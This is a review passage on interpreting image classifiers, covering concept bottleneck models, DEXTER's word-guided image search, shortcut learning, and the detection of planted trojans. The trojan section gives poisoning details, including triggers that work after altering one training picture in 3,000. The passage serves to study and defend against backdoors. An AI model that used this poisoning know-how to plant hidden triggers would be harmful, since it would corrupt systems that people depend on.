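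A classifier can be accurate even when the words assigned to its features are meaningless. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that first score a list of named concepts and then predict the class from those scores. Many recent versions compute the scores by applying a linear map $W_1$ to the image features $g(x)$, then predict the class with a second linear map $W_2$. The result, $W_2W_1g(x)$, is the same as applying a single matrix to the features, so the concepts in between need not mean anything. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, such models kept more than 85% accuracy when the concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. Tapli and colleagues recommend comparing relevant and irrelevant vocabularies as a standard test. TEXTER and FaithTrace would return their top three phrases even from a list of legal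 terms, so their scores for such a list would be a useful baseline.

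## Images and reports for a whole class, tested on known shortcuts

TEXTER and FaithTrace explain one photograph at a time, whereas *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) describes a whole class without using any photographs. It searches for words that make an image generator produce pictures the classifier assigns to the chosen class. A language model then writes a report on those pictures.

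DEXTER starts from a class output rather than from activations recorded for a picture, so it is not decoding in the strict sense. Its words and pictures are still evidence of what the classifier has learned, because the classifier's weights determine which words succeed.

### Searching for a prompt

Activation maximisation searches for an input that strongly activates a chosen output or internal neuron. In an early example, Simonyan and colleagues searched for an image with a high logit. Later methods added penalties or image generators to keep the results realistic.

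Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *DiffExplainer*, use a text-to-image diffusion model $G$ for this purpose and search over its text input $t$:

$$\hat t = \arg\min_t\ -\log p_c\big(G(t)\big)$$

This text input is a list of numbers that need not match any words, so a person can't read it. DEXTER restricts the search to real words:

1. BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, receives a sentence such as "a picture of a …" with up to six words missing. A trainable vector in front of the sentence steers its choices.
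2. Stable Diffusion draws a picture from the completed sentence.
3. The frozen classifier scores the picture. The gradient of the loss flows back through the generator and BERT to the vector, which is the only part that training changes.
4. Over up to 5,000 rounds, the method collects 50 pictures that the classifier assigns to the class. GPT-4o mini captions each one, and a second instance of the same model reads the captions and writes a report on the class's key attributes and possible biases.

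### The loss for classes and for features

The target can be a class or an internal feature. The loss for a target neuron with output $n$ is

$$\ell(n) = \begin{cases} -n & \text{for a feature neuron} \\ -\log n & \text{for a class neuron} \end{cases}$$

For a class neuron, $n$ is the probability after the softmax. In the cat and dog example, the loss for dog is −log 0.88, or 0.13. Adding the grass channel doesn't change this loss, because grass raises both logits equally, so the search can't lower the loss by drawing grass. If the user targets the grass channel instead, the loss is −2 and keeps falling as more grass appears.

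The class loss also flattens as the class probability rises. Raising the probability from 1% to 10% lowers the loss by 2.3, but raising it from 90% to 99% lowers the loss by only 0.1. Once one cue produces a high probability, further evidence barely lowers the loss, so the pictures may leave out other features that the classifier uses.

The gradient passes through so many layers that it is often too weak to train the vector. For each blank $i$, DEXTER therefore remembers the word $y_i$ whose pictures have had the lowest average loss so far, and rewards BERT for choosing it again:

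$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k \ell(n_k) - \sum_i \log s_{i,y_i}$$

Here $s_{i,y_i}$ is the probability BERT gives to the remembered word. Carnemolla and colleagues tested this on 30 ImageNet classes by generating 100 pictures from each final prompt. With the extra term, a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks assigned 75% of the pictures to the target class, compared with 12% without it. The search may therefore depend more on its memory of which words worked than on the gradient.

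Prompts with only the class name reached 65%. The researchers chose the classes from Salient ImageNet, a dataset in which people judged whether each of a class's five most important features belongs to the object or merely accompanies it. DEXTER's prompts raised the rate from 43% to 63% for the 15 classes where all five features merely accompany the object, but only from 86% to 88% for the 15 classes where all five belong to it.

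### What a class-wide account adds

When Pennisi and colleagues searched for "bee" on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, they got pictures of flowers with no bees. A variant restricted to real words gave "a picture of flower cluster" for the robust ResNet-50. On CaffeNet, the pictures for "dog sled" showed dogs, snow and trees but no sled.

A heatmap over a photograph of a bee on a flower might mark both, but it can't show what the classifier would do with the flower alone. A picture generated for a class suggests a rule for the whole class, without the need to compare many heatmaps. It can also show a combination that none of the available photographs contain.

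An older method, which used a generator trained on a fixed set of photographs, kept generating images of bees. Pennisi and colleagues argue that this method could hide the bias because it can generate only what its training photographs contain. A text-to-image model can generate a wider range of images, but its generative prior still influences which ones the search finds.

If the classifier labels a picture of flowers "bee", flowers can be enough to produce that label, but the classifier may still use the insect in real photographs of bees. ImageNet also has only a handful of flower classes, and the softmax divides 100% among the 1,000 labels, so "bee" may be the closest label available for many flowers.

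Pennisi and colleagues also tried to detect such cases automatically. They generated a picture for each of a class's five main features and measured how much of the picture the named object filled. If it filled too little, they counted the feature as spurious, meaning that it accompanies the object but isn't part of it. They compared the results with the human judgements in Salient ImageNet for 90 classes. For living things, agreement exceeded 80% when people had judged either all five features or none of them spurious. It fell to about 50% for classes with a mixture.

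The researchers suspect that many of these disagreements come from errors in the human judgements, which were based on heatmaps of single images. They may be right, but the comparison can't settle it, because nobody knows independently which features the classifier relies on. Datasets with a known bias provide a better test.

### Waterbirds and blond hair

In the Waterbirds dataset, most water birds appear on water and most land birds on land, so a classifier can do well by using the background. DEXTER found the words "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for land birds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for water birds. All eight words describe the surroundings. In CelebA, few of the blond people are men. For a classifier of blond hair, DEXTER found "woman" and "girl", which point to this known bias, and "person" and "head", which are uninformative.

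Carnemolla and colleagues then used CLIP to sort the training photographs by their similarity to these words. This separated typical pictures from exceptions, such as water birds on land. They retrained the classifier with a method that focuses on the group with the worst results. The table shows the accuracy for that group. B2T and LADDER also use language to find biases, but they need training pictures.

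| How the groups were found | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No groups, ordinary training | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| Human labels | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| B2T | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| LADDER | 92.4% | 89.2% |
| DEXTER | 90.5% | 91.3% |

DEXTER's words were about as useful as human labels. DEXTER can find the words without photographs, but sorting and retraining require photographs. The accuracy shows only that the words let CLIP separate the groups. Someone who guessed "land" and "water" from the two class names might have done equally well without examining the classifier.

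### The bias reports and the user study

To test the written reports, Carnemolla and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell people aged 20–29 from people aged 50–59. One learned from balanced data, and the other from data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. DEXTER produced a report on each age group for each classifier.

Both reports on the biased classifier mentioned the planted imbalance, and neither report on the balanced classifier did. But the reports on the biased classifier also listed biases that nobody had planted. The report on the younger group put skin tone and idealised facial features first and described the focus on men as "slight". The report on the older group criticised a preference for lighter skin and youthful looks. These claims could come from the classifier, the image generator, or associations the language model learned about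 bias, and the experiment can't separate them. A reader who didn't know about the planted bias would have had no reason to single it out from the others.

In the user study, 100 online workers rated the four reports from 1 to 5, with an average of 4.01. But the questions told them which bias the classifier had, or that the researchers had removed it, and asked whether the report identified this correctly. Because the workers already knew the answer, the study didn't test whether a report would help them discover a bias.

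The researchers also compared each report with one that the same language model wrote from captions of real training pictures. The average similarity was 0.90 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. All the reports follow the same template and discuss the same age groups, so the score would probably be high anyway. Comparing reports on the biased classifier with those on the balanced one would give a useful baseline.

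The researchers also tested whether the language model had invented the cues in its reports. For each of the 30 ImageNet classes, they added cues from the report to the prompt "a picture of a [class name]". On average, the share of pictures that the classifier assigned to the class rose from 65% to 81%. It rose for 20 classes, stayed the same for seven that were already at 100%, and fell for three. The clearest failure was "rifle", which fell from 85% to 68% with a prompt that included "individuals in dark clothing".

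Some of these gains may come from the image generator instead of the classifier. For "puck", the rate rose from 0% to 79% when the prompt mentioned ice hockey, perhaps because Stable Diffusion had drawn the wrong kind of puck without that cue. For "miniskirt", the added cue was "women wearing miniskirts", which just repeats the object. A better test would add or remove the cue in real photographs while leaving the object unchanged.

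### A white patch that gives away the class

In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) planted a much simpler shortcut, a white 4×4-pixel square added to every training picture in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The square's position depended on the class, so a network could learn to find the square and ignore the rest of the picture.

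The researchers trained CNNs, vision transformers and multilayer perceptrons on each dataset. Multilayer perceptrons connect every pixel to every unit and have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. All three kinds of network were almost perfect on test pictures with the square and much worse on pictures without it. The drop was largest for the transformers and smallest for the CNNs. Higher learning rates and longer training made the networks rely more on the square.

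Suhail and Sethi then inverted the trained networks by training an image generator to produce varied pictures that the classifier assigns to a given class, with penalties that keep the pictures smooth. The shortcut was strongest in the transformers' pictures, which were highly distorted and consisted mainly of traces of the square. The perceptrons' pictures mixed the square with features of the real classes, and the CNNs' showed the most recognisable shapes.

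The order matches the drops in accuracy, which suggests that the pictures reflect how much each network relied on the square. But the comparison covers only three kinds of network, and the researchers judged the pictures by eye. The distortion is also ambiguous, since transformers may be harder to invert. This shortcut was unusually easy to learn, because it predicted the class in every training picture.

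### Trojans that people had to identify

A trojan is a planted rule that makes a network give a certain label whenever a picture contains a certain trigger. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet by altering or relabelling a small share of the training pictures. For patch and style triggers, one picture in 3,000 was enough.

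| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the picture | Smiley emoji gives "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style of the whole picture | Jaguar pattern gives "vizsla", a dog breed | 82–100% |
| Object naturally in the picture | Fork gives "cicada" | 31–43% |

They first tested 16 saliency methods on pictures that already contained the trigger patch. Even so, most were little better at marking the patch than a simple edge detector.

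They then tested nine methods that create pictures of possible triggers without an example. For each method, 100 people looked at the pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best method, people chose correctly 49% of the time on average. None of the methods reliably revealed the style triggers. Pictures that maximised the class output worked better than pictures that maximised individual internal neurons, probably because several neurons together detect a trigger.

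*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that used the same network. One team beat the 49% record with a generator trained to produce patches that cause the planted error without resembling the target class. Style triggers remained hard to find.

The competition also had four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Of five entries, two identified all four, two identified three, and one identified only the spoon. Both teams that identified all four compared the altered network with a clean one. One used TextCAVs, a version of TCAV that represents each concept by CLIP's embedding of its name, to look for concepts that affected the altered network more than the clean one.

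This comparison is much less useful for detecting a bias that comes from ordinary training data. Another ImageNet classifier would probably associate bees with flowers too, so subtracting its sensitivities would remove the flower cue.

Another team found that maximising a class's logit tended to reveal stronger, natural features of the class instead of the trojans. DEXTER also maximises a class output, so it may have the same problem. For example, it might find flowers for "bee" because they are a strong cue, but miss a rarer or weaker one.

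### When the user doesn't know what to look for

In these tests, people knew that a trigger existed, and most chose it from a short list. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when people don't know that one exists. They trained classifiers on X-rays and dog photographs in which a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background indicated one of the classes. They then tested heatmaps, TCAV and a method that ranks the most influential training pictures.

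Heatmaps and TCAV could detect the tag and the stripes when the user already suspected and tested for them, but they worked less well for the blur. When the user had only pictures without the cue, explanations of the biased classifiers were too similar to those of normal ones to reveal the problem reliably. Heatmaps also caused false alarms by marking a cue that a normal classifier didn't use.

The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a classifier for use. None of the methods helped participants who hadn't been warned about possible cues. Only TCAV helped those who had, and only with visible cues. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) similarly found that existing methods can detect networks with starkly abnormal behaviour but struggle with subtler problems. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation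 methods may detect unknown cues.

DEXTER may have an advantage here because it creates its own pictures, so the user doesn't need a photograph that contains the cue. One could test this by giving people reports on biased and normal classifiers without saying which is which.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) replaces the human investigator with a language model. The agent, SAIA, proposes a cue, generates or edits pictures to test it, and revises its explanation if the scores don't match its predictions. The paper tests SAIA on 130 artificial recognition systems with 18 types of planted cue, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores when there is no beach.

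SAIA's explanations predicted the systems' scores better than those of agents that didn't revise their answers. SAIA did less well when the cue was counterintuitive, as with an apron detector that gives higher scores to aprons worn by men. This suggests that the language model's prior associations influence what SAIA finds.

In another test, ten systems had two cues each. SAIA found both cues in 80% of cases when a system required both, but in only 20% when either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding the first. DEXTER's class loss flattens out, which could have a similar effect.

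Li and colleagues built these systems by combining an object detector with a second network that checks for the cue and lowers the score if it is missing. The dependence on the cue is therefore a rule they added, not something a network learned from data. The benchmark can test whether an investigator finds a dependence in a system's behaviour, but not whether a method can decode that dependence from a trained network's activations.

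### Cues nobody planted

When researchers plant a cue, they know the right answer and can measure how often a method finds it. These success rates may not carry over to natural biases. Casper and colleagues point out that trojans usually create a strong link between trigger and label, so finding them may be much easier than finding real faults. Natural cues are often only partly predictive, occur together with many others, and blend into the object or scene.

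Planting one cue also doesn't show what else the network has learned. If a DEXTER report mentions skin tone as well as the planted gender imbalance, we can't call the skin tone claim false without testing whether the classifier responds to skin tone. A method can therefore score well on planted cues and still make many unsupported claims about other cues.

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein's *DiG-IN* looks for cues that nobody planted, also using a diffusion model. It adjusts the model's starting noise and text input at every step, so the search isn't limited to pictures that a short prompt can describe. But it doesn't explain the resulting pictures in words.

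In one experiment, researchers edited photographs to strengthen or weaken a single neuron's activation while keeping the main object nearly unchanged. For a photograph of a fiddler crab, weakening one neuron's activation removed the sand and lowered the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" from 93% to 4%. For a prairie chicken, weakening another's removed the dry grass and lowered the confidence from 87% to 1%. These effects are large, but the examples were selected, and the image generator may also have made other changes.

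A cue can also raise the score of a class when the object itself is absent. Strengthening a feature linked to "great white shark" changed the surface of the water in photographs of a fireboat and an alligator but added no shark. The probability of "great white shark" still rose from 2% to 29% for the fireboat photograph and from 9% to 41% for the alligator photograph.

In another experiment, Augustin and colleagues searched for pictures on which two classifiers disagree. They compared a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet with CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes. The search produced waffles that CLIP labelled "waffle iron", stone bridges that it labelled "steel arch bridge", and ordinary spoons on wooden tables that it labelled "wooden spoon".

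The researchers then found real photographs of the same scenes in a large online collection, and CLIP made the same mistakes on them, so the image generator can't be the cause. CLIP also makes the bridge error on ImageNet's validation set, where it labels 14% of viaduct photographs "steel arch bridge".
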